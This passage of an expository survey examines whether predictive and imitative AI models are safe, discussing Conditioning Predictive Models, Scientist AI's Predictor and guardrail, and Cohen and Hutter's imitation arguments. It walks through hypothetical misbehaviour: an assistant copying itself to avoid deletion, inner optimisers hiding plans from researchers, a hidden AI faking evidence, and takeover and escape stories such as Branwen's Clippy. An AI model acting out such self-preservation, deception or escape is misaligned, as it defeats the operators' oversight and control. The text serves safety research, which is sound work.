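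The calculation assumes the work is good, but a prompt can often include only a claim that it is. Most documents with "full solution" in the title are probably by people who overrate their own work, and some are jokes. Hubinger and colleagues suggest ruling out jokes with further observations, such as endorsements by known researchers and the document still being online on days other than 1 April. But evidence that the work is good rules out explanations that are harmless as well as useless, which makes it more likely that an AI wrote the document.

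The danger also depends on which period the model is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2023 that the models of the time mostly wrote as if in the present, even when a prompt gave a future date. This would keep future AI systems out of the predictions. But people today are even less likely to produce a brilliant result than people in twenty years, so if a prompt asks for one set in the present, a hidden AI could be its most likely source.

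Hubinger and colleagues have little direct evidence. GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI, and when they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model completed the sentence with "an AI writer". When they put the same words at the start of the article, it gave the name Sophia. The model may have picked up signs of AI authorship in its own text, but perhaps such notes are more common at the end of an article when an AI wrote it. Its further training may also have made it more likely to call itself an AI. Hubinger and colleagues left open whether models attribute expert work to AI more often in fields where AI outperforms people. Other experiments address the related question of how training text about AI affects a model's behaviour.

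### Trying to make the predicted author human

As a remedy, Hubinger and colleagues favour having the model predict people, ideally people doing excellent work in a world without powerful AI. This is difficult because every method has to work through observations.

The simplest method is to name a human author in the prompt. Suppose that every human report in the invented example has a human byline, and that 10% of the AI reports falsely have one too. A prompt with a human byline then matches 99 human reports and 100 AI reports, so the probability of an AI author falls from 91% to about 50%. Developers could improve on this by labelling all training documents with their true source and date, then putting a trusted source's label in the prompt. But someone could still fake a label, and a deceptive AI would have good reason to publish under a human name.

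Earlier dates work better in principle, as the last row of the table shows. One option is to train only on documents from before AI systems wrote much, but this excludes recent data and limits what users can plausibly ask for. The other is to train on everything and then write prompts that describe a past that never happened. If a prompt describes a nuclear war in 2020, a model trained on data up to 2022 has overwhelming evidence against it in its training data. The model might continue the text as if the war had happened, as intended, but it might also treat the text as fiction or as the work of someone who has tampered with the records.

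A third approach is to describe a world in which AI progress has stopped, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make advanced chips. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war that some AI safety researchers survive. The scenario doesn't have to be desirable, because the predicted researchers only have to work out the answer, which people in the real world can then use.

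This approach could fail because a superintelligence might already exist in secret and fake the evidence of a disaster. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an AI that would fake everything in the prompt, and 1 in 4,000 to a real disaster after which people write the report. Given the prompt, the hidden AI is four times as likely as the real disaster, so its probability is 80%. Adding more details about the disaster makes this worse, because each detail makes a real disaster less probable, while the hidden AI can fake them all. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the true risk would be lower than this reasoning suggests, because a real AI wouldn't know exactly what people were going to put in their prompts and so couldn't fake everything.

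Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict any. This requires a nearly perfect filter, since any AI text that gets through teaches the model that such text can appear. Even that filter may not be enough, because a dangerous AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.

Another idea is to split a large problem into parts and ask for a little progress on each. A month of good research is more plausible as human work than a complete solution is. But users can't safely put the results into the next prompt, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI. The risk also grows with repeated requests. If each of twelve requests independently has a 4.5% chance of drawing on a misaligned author, the chance that at least one does is about 42%. The risk wouldn't accumulate this way if a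 single fact that the model already knew determined whether all twelve drew on a misaligned author.

The most reliable remedy is to ask the model for less advanced work. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking for nothing beyond what a group of highly capable people could accomplish in about five years under perfect conditions. Above that level, they think no prompt can make a human author plausible. They also advise against asking for better work than the model can produce, since this makes an AI author more likely without improving the output.

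Chatbot prompts usually present the next speaker as an AI, even though *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls it highly unsafe to ask a powerful predictor to predict itself or another AI system. But a chatbot that predicts a person will claim to be a person, which misleads its users. One suggested solution is to have one model predict a helpful person's answer and a second model rewrite that answer so that it truthfully presents the speaker as an AI.

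### Human authors and human drives

Hubinger and colleagues consider text by people, even unusual people, fairly safe to predict. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues are more worried, because a model may pick up human drives from such text, including self-preservation.

Most people want to stay alive, and this rarely endangers anyone else. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, explain why the same drive could be more dangerous in an AI. Even a system that only imitates human goals and ways of thinking could surpass people, because many copies of it can run in parallel and exchange information very quickly. If such a system also acted in the world, an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation might be enough to cause serious harm.

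For example, suppose a company uses a base model to write the next entry in an automated assistant's log, and the latest entry is a notice that the operators will delete the assistant tonight. In human writing, characters who learn they are about to die often plead or try to escape, so an accurate model will give some probability to an entry in which the assistant tries to copy itself to another computer. If the model produces that entry and a program runs the commands in it, the assistant will actually try to copy itself, even though predicting the entry didn't require the model to prefer survival.

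If the network is only imitating a character, its behaviour should depend on how that character is portrayed. There should be fewer escape attempts when the log shows the assistant calmly accepting its deletion. A drive of the network's own would appear however the assistant was portrayed. The two papers give reasons to expect imitated drives, but they don't establish that training would turn these drives into a stable preference of the network. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent even the imitation by marking people's claims separately from facts in the training data.

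Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that predicted people might realise they are only predictions. Suppose a company makes its decisions by having a model continue an interview with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates. After enough oddly specific questions about running one company, the predicted Gates might conclude that he is in a simulation and that someone is using his answers. It isn't clear what he would say next. A predictor could avoid this by never predicting that a character notices anything odd, but that might make its predictions less accurate.

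### A model that takes itself for a character

In these examples, the character is someone other than the model. Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) describes a model that starts to identify with a character. The model, HQU, trains on rewards in simulated games and on many other tasks, including predicting text. It processes an old web page about Clippy, a fictional AI that behaves well at first but later turns on people to make paperclips.

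To predict what Clippy will say, HQU has to model Clippy's situation, which closely resembles its own. Assuming that it is Clippy slightly improves HQU's predictions, so HQU gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.001%. It then works out that Clippy would eventually seize control of the computers that set its reward. The reward would be so enormous that even a tiny chance of being Clippy outweighs everything else, so HQU starts to favour actions that Clippy would take. It treats these actions as further evidence that it is Clippy, so the probability rises to 0.1% and keeps climbing. Finally, HQU breaks into a poorly secured website and copies itself to another computer.

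Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument they find in the story, for a system that learns only to imitate human text:

1. The imitator comes to believe that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI.
2. It continues the story as it expects the story to go.
3. In the story, the AI takes control and causes human extinction, so the imitator does the same.

They think the first premise is unlikely to hold by accident. The imitator's training data come from people, so "people on Earth wrote this" is a better explanation than "this comes from inside a story about a superintelligence". They accept that someone could deliberately make the premise hold by starting such a story in the prompt.

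Their main reply concerns the third premise. A person writes the story, and no person knows how to take over the world. The writer can say that the AI defeated every army, but the text won't contain working instructions for doing it. Cohen and Hutter ask the reader to imagine writing such a story in an online document while a computer carries out the main character's actions on the internet. The character would not take over the world, and neither would a system that accurately predicted what the writer would type.

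Much of Branwen's plot depends on rewards, which the reconstruction leaves out. A prediction-only system has no expected reward to multiply by the chance that it is Clippy. If it gave that hypothesis a probability of 0.001%, the hypothesis would get roughly that much weight in its predictions. The spiral in which HQU's actions confirm its identity as Clippy also couldn't occur during pre-training on recorded text. Something similar could happen later, when the model generates a long text and each sentence in Clippy's voice makes the next one more likely. According to Cohen and Hutter, Branwen considers the scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

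The reply is a good answer to the worry about extinction but a weaker one to worries about smaller harms. HQU escapes by a standard method, typing a database command into a web form that fails to check its input. People have described this method accurately many times, so a predicted character could use it successfully. The reply also depends on the author being human. If a prompt calls for a plan better than any person could write, the calculation about research reports applies, and the predicted author may well be an AI. The predictor would then have to work out the plan itself, so the danger depends on whether it can plan better than the people whose text it learned from.

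### Whose goal it is

Whether a predicted agent's goal counts as the system's goal depends partly on how "goal" is defined. If having a goal requires an internal search, the network may qualify, since it may run one while working out what a scheming official would write. But the official's goal comes from the prompt, and a different prompt would supply a different goal. Under Dennett's intentional stance, an observer attributes goals to a system in order to predict its behaviour. Such an observer might reasonably attribute the official's goal to the whole system, but the attribution would stop being useful when the next document began.

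For someone harmed by a single output, it hardly matters whether the harmful goal belonged to the forecaster or to the agent it predicted. If health ministry staff carry out a predicted official's plan to keep emergency powers, the result is the same as if the forecaster had formed that goal itself.

Whether harmful plans come from the predicted author or from the model itself matters to someone trying to prevent the harm. Suppose the ministry gives the model the same task under many different authors' names. If the harmful plans appear only under some names, better prompts may be enough. If they appear under all of them, the fault is probably in the training or the network. The test can fail if all the prompts share a feature that suggests the same kind of author, such as an implausibly high standard of work.

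The difference also affects what researchers can learn by looking inside the network. An inner optimiser with its own goal might have a reason to hide its plans from them, but a network that merely predicts a liar doesn't, because disguising its internal computation wouldn't improve the prediction. Researchers with good enough tools might therefore find the liar's real purpose in the network's activity, even if the text conceals it. Reading the text would not be enough, even if it includes reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, because the predicted agent is the author of that reasoning too.

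The distinction between the predictor and the characters it predicts becomes less useful when the predictor keeps predicting the same character for a long time. Suppose a company connects a predictor to email and a bank account, and saves everything the predicted assistant writes for use in later prompts. The assistant could then pursue a goal for months, even though the network only predicts the next word. The network's own lack of goals would give no protection, because nothing in the network would push the assistant to stop. The company could still stop the assistant by deleting the saved text, unless the assistant had already used the bank account to rent another computer and start a copy of itself there.

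## The view that a good imitator of humans would not seize control

The danger from a predicted author depends on who the author is. People wrote most of the text that base models learn from, and no person has ever taken over the world. Cohen and Hutter, who also reject the arguments about hidden subagents, conclude from this that a system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction.

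### Takeover as bad imitation

Their argument has four steps:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would then accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore differ from people in two obvious ways.
4. Training an imitator makes it harder to distinguish from a person, so an advanced imitator would probably not do this.

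Cohen and Hutter think this makes the opposite conclusion surprising enough that anyone who defends it should justify every step, though they don't claim that it settles the matter. They also contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent, rather than as human-like, as possible. They want regulators to restrict those agents without placing the same burden on imitators.

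The argument relies on training to remove inhuman behaviour, but the logarithmic loss penalises rare inhuman actions only lightly. Suppose a network gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an action that nobody in its data ever takes. This raises its average loss by only −ln(0.999), or about 0.001, and the pressure to correct it shrinks as the probability falls. A user who ran the network 1,000 times could expect to see the action about once. Taking over the world would require a long series of such actions, which is far less likely unless the first one makes the rest more probable. That can happen in a long text, because the model tends to settle on imitating one author as it writes.

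### Whether optimal action is the simpler rule

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger gave a reason to expect a more systematic error. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible network that favours simple explanations should learn something close to a planning process, though probably not exactly the one people use. For example, a person may plan only a few years ahead or want only a limited amount of something, while the network learns to plan without that limit.

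Cohen and Hutter reconstruct this as an argument about simplicity. "Achieve X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would". An imitator might therefore model some of the actions in its data as optimal, then act optimally in similar situations. For many goals, the optimal plan would start with gaining control over humanity and its resources.

Their main reply is that one model has to fit the whole dataset. Most of the data show people planning in the ordinary human way, so the network has to represent human planning anyway. The rule "act as a human would, except in situations A, B and C, where you should act optimally for X, Y and Z" is longer than the same rule without the exceptions. Optimal planning may be simple by itself, but adding it to a model of people makes the model more complicated. A dataset of only optimal actions would avoid this added complexity, but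 people can't generally recognise optimal actions, so it is unclear how anyone could collect such a dataset.

They also repeat that human planning falls well short of ideal planning. For example, a person who spends hours worrying about the wording of a paper doesn't first take over the world to make sure the paper is good.

This reply is strong for an ideal statistical predictor, which would quickly discard the hypothesis that its data came from an unlimited planner, because such a planner would have behaved differently from everyone in the data. A neural network might learn more unevenly. It could pick up the general idea of planning suddenly and learn the human limits on it only later, leaving a dangerous period in between. But during pre-training on recorded text, nobody needs to act on the network's output. The more lasting problem is that some limits might never show up in the data.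 Cohen and Hutter argue that if a small change to the model would explain the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make it. But if two models differ only in situations that nobody has recorded, they will have the same training loss.

Krueger was very uncertain how much the problem matters. He noted that an imperfect imitation might be good enough, and that developers could choose a type of model that can't easily represent planning. A commenter suggested that a second program, a discriminator, could check whether the imitator's actions were distinguishable from a person's. The discriminator would easily detect a forcible takeover of an AI laboratory, but it might need access to the imitator's internal states to detect subtler plans. Krueger replied that he didn't expect anyone to achieve such ideal imitation on a deadline.

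### An imitator that asks for help

Even an imitator that is usually accurate can make one mistake that leads to a situation unlike anything in its training. Earlier theory mostly avoided this by assuming that the environment restarts, as if a learner driver got a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for a world that never restarts. It works as follows:

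1. The imitator starts with a collection of possible models of the person it is imitating, each with a weight. Whenever the person chooses an action, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a shortlist. A model stays on the shortlist if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is a small number.
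3. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives it.
4. These probabilities add up to less than 1 if the models disagree. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person to choose.

Suppose two models of a clerk remain on the shortlist. One gives an 80% chance that she approves a request, and the other gives 60%. The imitator approves the request 60% of the time, rejects it 20% of the time, and asks the clerk the remaining 20% of the time. If any model on the shortlist gave approval a probability of zero, the imitator would never approve the request by itself.

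This also offers some protection against the scheming minds in Christiano's argument. As long as the correct model of the person is on the shortlist, their program couldn't make the imitator take an action that model ruled out, even if the program had matched the data perfectly for years. In the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Cohen presents the design as a way to limit what inner optimisers could accomplish, but cautions that eliminating them in practice may not be easy.

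Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The agent includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. A client quits once the recommendations are 100 times more likely under some other set of tastes than under the client's own. No client quit in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each. The imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times per run on average, or with about 4% of client requests, since only three in eight steps involve a request.

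### What the theorem guarantees

Cohen and colleagues prove that the correct model of the person stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that model's starting weight. If w is 0.1 and α is 0.001, the probability is at least 99%.

As long as the correct model stays there, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. The person also chooses some actions when asked. If the chance of asking is θ, the total probability of an action is therefore at most (1 + θ) times what it would be if the person always chose. With a 20% chance of asking, a sequence of 100 actions could be up to 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, times as likely as under the person alone. With a 1% chance, it could be only 2.7 times as likely. The guarantee therefore depends on questions becoming rare. The paper proves that they do, by showing that the expected sum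 of θ³ over all time is at most:

s = (number of possible actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The main result is about events that would be very unlikely if the person had acted the whole time. If p is the probability of such an event under the person, the probability that it happens under the imitator while the correct model stays on the shortlist also has a limit. For extremely small p, this limit is roughly:

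t² × s / (ln(1/p))³

where t is the number of steps. The limit approaches zero as p does, so an event that the person would almost never cause eventually becomes unlikely under the imitator too.

However, the limit falls very slowly as p shrinks. With two possible actions, ten steps, and the values of w and α above, it drops below 1 only if p is smaller than about 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, so it would guarantee nothing about any realistic danger. The method may work much better than the theorem can prove. In the restaurant example, if all the models start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the imitator needed only a few hundred questions.

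The theorem also rests on several assumptions:

- **The correct model is in the collection.** Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the real person. They think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid bad events if the closest available model did, but they haven't proved it.
- **The designers choose α well.** It should be a few orders of magnitude below w, which they have to estimate. Making α ten times smaller cuts the chance of losing the correct model by a factor of ten, but makes s a thousand times larger.
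- **Actions have the same effects whoever chooses them.** The person's own behaviour also must not depend on which earlier actions the imitator chose.
- **The person is available and the imitator can identify the person's choices.** It learns only from actions that it knows the person took.

If the correct model drops off the shortlist, the limit on bad events no longer applies. In the example with w = 0.1, this could happen up to 1% of the time. The theorem also gives no protection against harm that the person would be fairly likely to cause.

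The proof relies on an explicit shortlist of models and a person to consult when they disagree. A base model is a single network and has neither. A later paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), describes the original help-asking imitator as intractable, so developers can't simply build it as defined. The theorem shows that safe imitation is possible under certain conditions, but not that ordinary pre-training achieves it.

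### Power that nobody has had

Critics of the indistinguishability argument point out that people may have failed to take control of humanity only because they couldn't. Many people have sought great power, and some took as much as they could get. If an imitator could take over, the historical record wouldn't show what a person would do in its place.

One argument for this view is that most people lose interest in further wealth and power after a certain point. Someone who received $10 million would probably invest it rather than risk it all for a chance at $10 trillion. But an accurate imitator of many people would reproduce the exceptions too. If one person in 100 would seize absolute power given the chance, the imitator can be expected to do so about once in every 100 runs that give it the same chance. Better training would not eliminate this behavior, because it would bring the rate closer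 to 1%.

The argument is better evidence that an imitator wouldn't exterminate humanity than that it wouldn't oppress people, because even most tyrants want people to rule, and extinction would kill their own families and friends. Both conclusions still require the network to extrapolate well to situations that appear in its data mainly as fiction or speculation.

### When the author is not one human

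Cohen and Hutter assume that people produced the actions in the training data. This is less true of a dataset that includes text from AI systems. If some of that text came from agents trained to achieve goals by any available means, a good imitator would learn to predict those agents as well. It could then behave unlike a human even though it imitated its training data accurately. Krueger had already noted that his concern applied to imitating anything whose decisions resemble long-term planning, not just humans.

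Unlike a human, an imitator can be run as many copies at high speed, and filtering the data wouldn't change that. Suppose a reliable official would do something disastrous on one working day in a million. If a government ran 10,000 accurate copies of him, each working 100 times as fast, they would do a million days' work every day. If the copies acted independently, the chance of at least one disaster per day would be about 63%. If they all received the same misleading message, they might all make the same mistake at once, which is less likely with 10,000 different officials.

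The copies could also achieve things together that no single official could. Each might behave exactly as he would, but nobody has observed how he behaves when he works alongside thousands of copies of himself. The theorem doesn't resolve this, because it compares the imitator with a person making the same decisions in the same world. People may react differently to an office that answers every letter within a second than to one that works at human speed.

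### Whether imitation reaches dangerous abilities

Some people make a simpler argument, that imitators are safe because they won't become powerful enough to take over. One commenter on Krueger's post argued that an imitation of a person might think extremely fast but wouldn't be superintelligent in quality.

A dispute about the chess program AlphaZero illustrates the possible limit. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Suppose developers trained a network on records of AlphaZero's progress up to a rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level. Sceptics think the network couldn't continue that progress to 3,500 without further training, because imitating the results of learning doesn't provide a way to keep learning. They expect the same problem in imitating human researchers, who spend months or years learning a new subject. Others reply that a better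 imitator could also imitate how people learn over long periods. Nobody has settled the matter by building such a system.

If the sceptics are right, developers who want more capable systems will have to add another kind of training, and the safety argument may then no longer hold. For example, suppose a network learns to play Pac-Man by imitating people who were always kind to the ghosts. If its developers then reward it for its score, it will probably stop being kind to the ghosts.

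Sharing human motives could keep imitators safe even as they become more capable. But if they are safe only because they are weak, any method that makes them strong removes that protection.

### Forecasters that imitate no one

The indistinguishability argument doesn't apply directly to systems such as weather models or the epidemic forecaster, because they don't imitate anyone whose restraint they could learn. The nearest equivalent argument is that a forecast chosen to manipulate people would usually be inaccurate. That holds when the forecast can't affect the outcome, but not for a bank run, where announcing a 90% chance of a run can help cause one, making the forecast accurate and disastrous.

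Krueger warned in the comments that supervised learning systems more generally might behave as if they wanted to influence the world, depending on the task and on details such as how developers select between models. He still saw some truth in the intuition that supervised learning is safe because it only optimizes performance on the current input.

Part of the theorem carries over to forecasting, because Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for predicting any sequence of data, without a human demonstrator. A forecaster could use the lowest probability on its shortlist for each outcome and leave the rest unassigned, as a sign that its models disagree. If the correct model is in the collection and α is small enough, the forecasts will very probably converge to the true probabilities, and the unassigned part will shrink towards zero. Using the lowest probability could stop a dishonest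 model on the shortlist from making a false alarm look certain. But the result applies to data that the forecasts don't influence, and it only makes the forecasts accurate. The imitator's version provides safety by copying a person who would avoid disasters, and a system forecasting an epidemic has no such person to copy.

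## The view that a predictor can be trained to have no stake in outcomes

If a forecaster has nobody to copy, its safety has to come from how people train and use it. The most detailed proposal for such training is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates how likely statements are to be true. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor disinterested because no part of its training depends on the effects of its answers. They argue that this training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, even if nobody can fully inspect its internal computation.

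### Claims and facts

The Predictor answers questions of the form "How likely is y, given x?", where y is a statement that is either true or false. Much ordinary text doesn't consist of such statements, and many of the statements it does contain are false. A step called contextualisation therefore rewrites the text before training. "Hello!" becomes a record that a certain person said hello, and a claim becomes a record that a named source made it at a certain time and place. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results enter the dataset as facts.

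Suppose a health ministry announces that the outbreak in the north is over. A base model learns to continue announcements like this, so given "The outbreak in the north is" under the ministry's letterhead, it would probably write "over". The Predictor's dataset would record only that the ministry said so. Whether the outbreak is really over becomes a hidden variable. Nobody has observed it, and the Predictor has to infer its probability. The design requires such a variable for every claim in the data.

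Some invented numbers show how the inference works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the outbreak is over before the ministry says anything. The ministry would announce the end of the outbreak 90% of the time if it were over and 40% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the probability after the announcement is:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49

Hospital records then show a rise in admissions, which has a 5% chance if the outbreak is over and a 60% chance if it isn't. The probability that the outbreak is over falls to about 7%. A base model might still write "over", because the ministry tends to write that.

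Bengio and colleagues expect hidden facts to become central to what the Predictor learns, because one fact can explain many records. A continuing outbreak, for example, would explain the admissions, a nurse's complaint on social media and another country's travel warning. They also expect the Predictor not to absorb human drives from human writing. If someone in the data begs not to die, the Predictor would treat this as evidence about that person rather than learn to beg itself.

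Users could still ask the Predictor how likely a particular official is to write a particular sentence. The paper argues that a good Predictor would, in principle, keep all the information a base model uses to predict the next word. Anyone who used these probabilities to generate documents would bring back the danger of predicted authors, and a later stage of the system would have to catch any harmful text.

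### A target that ignores consequences

The training objective measures how far the Predictor is from a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing the whole dataset. This reasoner starts with a very broad range of causal models of the world, typically giving simpler ones more weight, and updates on the data. The loss is zero only if the Predictor matches the posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because its answers, which can still be wrong, depend on the data and the starting assumptions, not on what they might lead to.

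The posterior generally can't be calculated exactly, so a second trained model, the Explainer, generates hidden statements worth considering. If someone asks whether hospitals will run out of beds in March, it might generate "A new variant is spreading". Suppose the Predictor gives this statement a 40% probability, and gives a shortage a 70% probability with a new variant and 20% without one. The combined answer is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. People can check at least some of the reasoning by reading the generated statements.

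The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it gets no feedback from the effects of deployed predictions. The paper also states this rule mathematically. If two futures share the same past and are equally likely in advance, training should treat a predictor that favours one the same as a predictor that favours the other.

In a simplified version of the paper's example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right every minute, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right comes true because the forecast influences the marker. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to +5 while staying accurate, by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is below +5 and 25% whenever it is above. But left and right are otherwise interchangeable, so a predictor that respects this symmetry must mirror its behaviour on the two sides of zero. If it forecasts 75% at −3, it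 has to forecast 25% at +3, which pushes the marker away from +5. It could still steer the marker to 0, because swapping left and right doesn't change that strategy.

The amount of protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. An epidemic, for example, has no obvious mirror image. The rule also applies to the training process, so a resulting predictor may still be asymmetrical, since an imperfect network can make lopsided errors by accident. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training satisfied the rule. They therefore need a further argument that accidental errors would rarely add up to something dangerous.

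### A guardrail that uses the Predictor

Before the system releases an answer, a program around the Predictor, called the scaffold, asks it how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out and how likely the harm is if it doesn't. The designers choose the harm, which the paper calls H. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold, α:

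ln(odds of H if released) − ln(odds of H if withheld) ≥ α

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

When risks are small, a change in log-odds mostly reflects the relative change in risk. If α is 0.5, an answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.3% is withheld, because the log-odds rise by 1.10. An answer that raises the risk from 10% to 12% is released, because the log-odds rise by only 0.20, even though it adds ten times as many percentage points. The designers would have to decide whether they want this trade-off.

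The paper also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This makes sense for the toxin but not for an epidemic warning, since withholding it could leave hospitals unprepared. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### What the safety bound says

A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a second threshold, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. Suppose the chance of H is 1 in 10,000 if the system never answers and 1 in 1,000 if it uses the Predictor. The log-odds rise by 2.3, so the Predictor is dangerous if A_safe is 1. The definition uses the ideal reasoner's probabilities, so it leaves out harms that there was no reason to expect from the data.

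To get past the guardrail, a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm. The argument is about harms that require many such errors or very large ones. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, groups with roughly the same loss, and define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band when the networks have random starting weights.
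- C_bad limits how much training can enlarge that fraction. If C_bad is 10, training makes dangerous Predictors at most ten times as common within any band.

The theorem is:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands can't exceed this limit either. If the worst band starts with one dangerous Predictor in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C_bad is 100 million, the limit rises to 10%.

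The bound applies at every step of training. This matters because the Predictor should eventually approach the posterior, but people will use it while it is still some distance away. The theorem doesn't show that either quantity is small, so the case for safety depends on the reasons for expecting them to be small.

For C_bad, the reason is consequence-invariance. Training gets no signal about the effects of deployment, so it can favour dangerous Predictors only if danger correlates with something that affects training, such as the size of the gradients. Researchers could compare networks with similar losses and test whether gradient size or similar features predict a harmless stand-in for danger. If they did, C_bad might be large.

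R_shell is harder to study. Networks with random weights almost never predict well, so random sampling would reveal very little about the low-loss bands that matter most. The paper suggests more specialised sampling methods and deliberate searches for dangerous Predictors. Such searches could refute the claim that R_shell is small but could not confirm it.

### When one mistake causes many errors

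Bengio and colleagues use a mental-health chatbot to show why dangerous Predictors should be rare. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If each misjudgement were independent and had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They caution that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

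A Predictor is much more likely to make every error needed for a harm if the errors have a common cause. Suppose a harm requires 20 misjudgements, each with a 1% chance. If they are independent, about one Predictor in 10⁴⁰ makes all of them. Now suppose one Predictor in 1,000 has learned the false rule that requests from government laboratories are always harmless, and all 20 questions involve such a laboratory. This one mistake causes all 20 misjudgements, so about one Predictor in 1,000 is dangerous. The fraction would be the same if the harm required 10,000 misjudgements of this kind. The average error rate on each question would rise only from 1% to about 1.1%.

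| Invented case | R_shell | C_bad | Highest possible chance of a dangerous Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1,000 | 10⁻³⁷ |
| Independent errors, strong effect of training | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Shared false rule | 0.001 | 10 | 1% |
| Shared false rule, stronger effect of training | 0.001 | 1,000 | 100%, so the bound gives no assurance |

The paper's appendix acknowledges this weakness in geometric terms. It treats a Predictor's errors as coordinates, one for each question. In the simplest case, Predictors with the same loss lie roughly on a sphere. Suppose there are a million questions, 100 of which matter for a particular harm, and a Predictor is dangerous only if those 100 questions account for at least 1% of its total squared error. On average, those questions account for only 0.01%. The paper's formula gives an upper bound of about e⁻¹⁸¹⁰⁰ on the fraction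 of Predictors that are dangerous, which is practically zero.

The result changes if the loss penalises errors on those 100 questions 10,000 times less than errors on the others. A typical Predictor in the same band would then have about half of its squared error on the 100 questions. These errors would still be dangerous only if they underestimated harm, but large ones would no longer be rare. The design therefore requires training to give real weight to questions about safety. That would help with known harms, but developers would also have to include the questions where an unexpected false rule makes a difference.

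### Inner optimisers

An inner optimiser could be another shared cause of errors, because one search process could produce every misjudgement its goal required. Bengio and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't depend on where the errors come from. A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly couldn't make the coordinated errors that a hidden goal would need. If the match were imperfect, an inner optimiser would either be visible in the Explainer's statements or have to produce a consistent pattern of false safety estimates, and they expect such patterns to be rare. The Predictor also has no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder to carry out.

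This reply depends on the argument that dangerous patterns of answers are rare. An unusual pattern can come from a simple program, so counting the possible patterns doesn't show how many networks contain such a program. A separate term in the appendix measures how much a network's random starting weights favour dangerous patterns compared with an even spread. The paper suggests that starting with predictions near 50% would help, since a harmful answer gets past the guardrail only if the estimate of harm is very low. But starting near 50% gives little assurance about networks that have already learned to give confident answers.

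Cohen and Hutter argue that a subagent would have no reason to believe in a future worth protecting. If they are right, the danger is smaller than the count of answer patterns suggests, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are.

### Forecasts that change events

When a forecast can affect the outcome, the design separates predicting the effects of an announcement from choosing what to announce. In the bank-run example, the scaffold would query the Predictor for the probability of a run if the newspaper announced 30%, 70%, or any other figure. The Predictor would treat each announcement as an action someone might take, and would receive no training signal from the consequences.

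The scaffold would then search for fixed points and find them at 10%, 60% and 90%. It would choose among them using a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. Under that rule, the newspaper would publish 10%. The forecast would still influence depositors, but people could see why the scaffold chose it and object.

For cases without a fixed point, the paper suggests a less reassuring fallback rule, which is to choose the forecast that would be most accurate after its release. In the intensive care example, where only a forecast above 70% triggers extra care, that forecast is 70%. It is 20 points too low, and the patients don't get the extra care. A forecast of 71% would save most of them, but it would be 51 points too high. The scaffold would therefore need a rule that also accounts for harm.

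The design also requires the Predictor to know how people would react to announcements that nobody has made before. Bengio and colleagues propose training it on small, deliberately created examples of forecasts that change outcomes. Experiments would be needed to find out whether the Predictor could use what it learns from these examples to predict how bank depositors would react.

### Whether "true" means true

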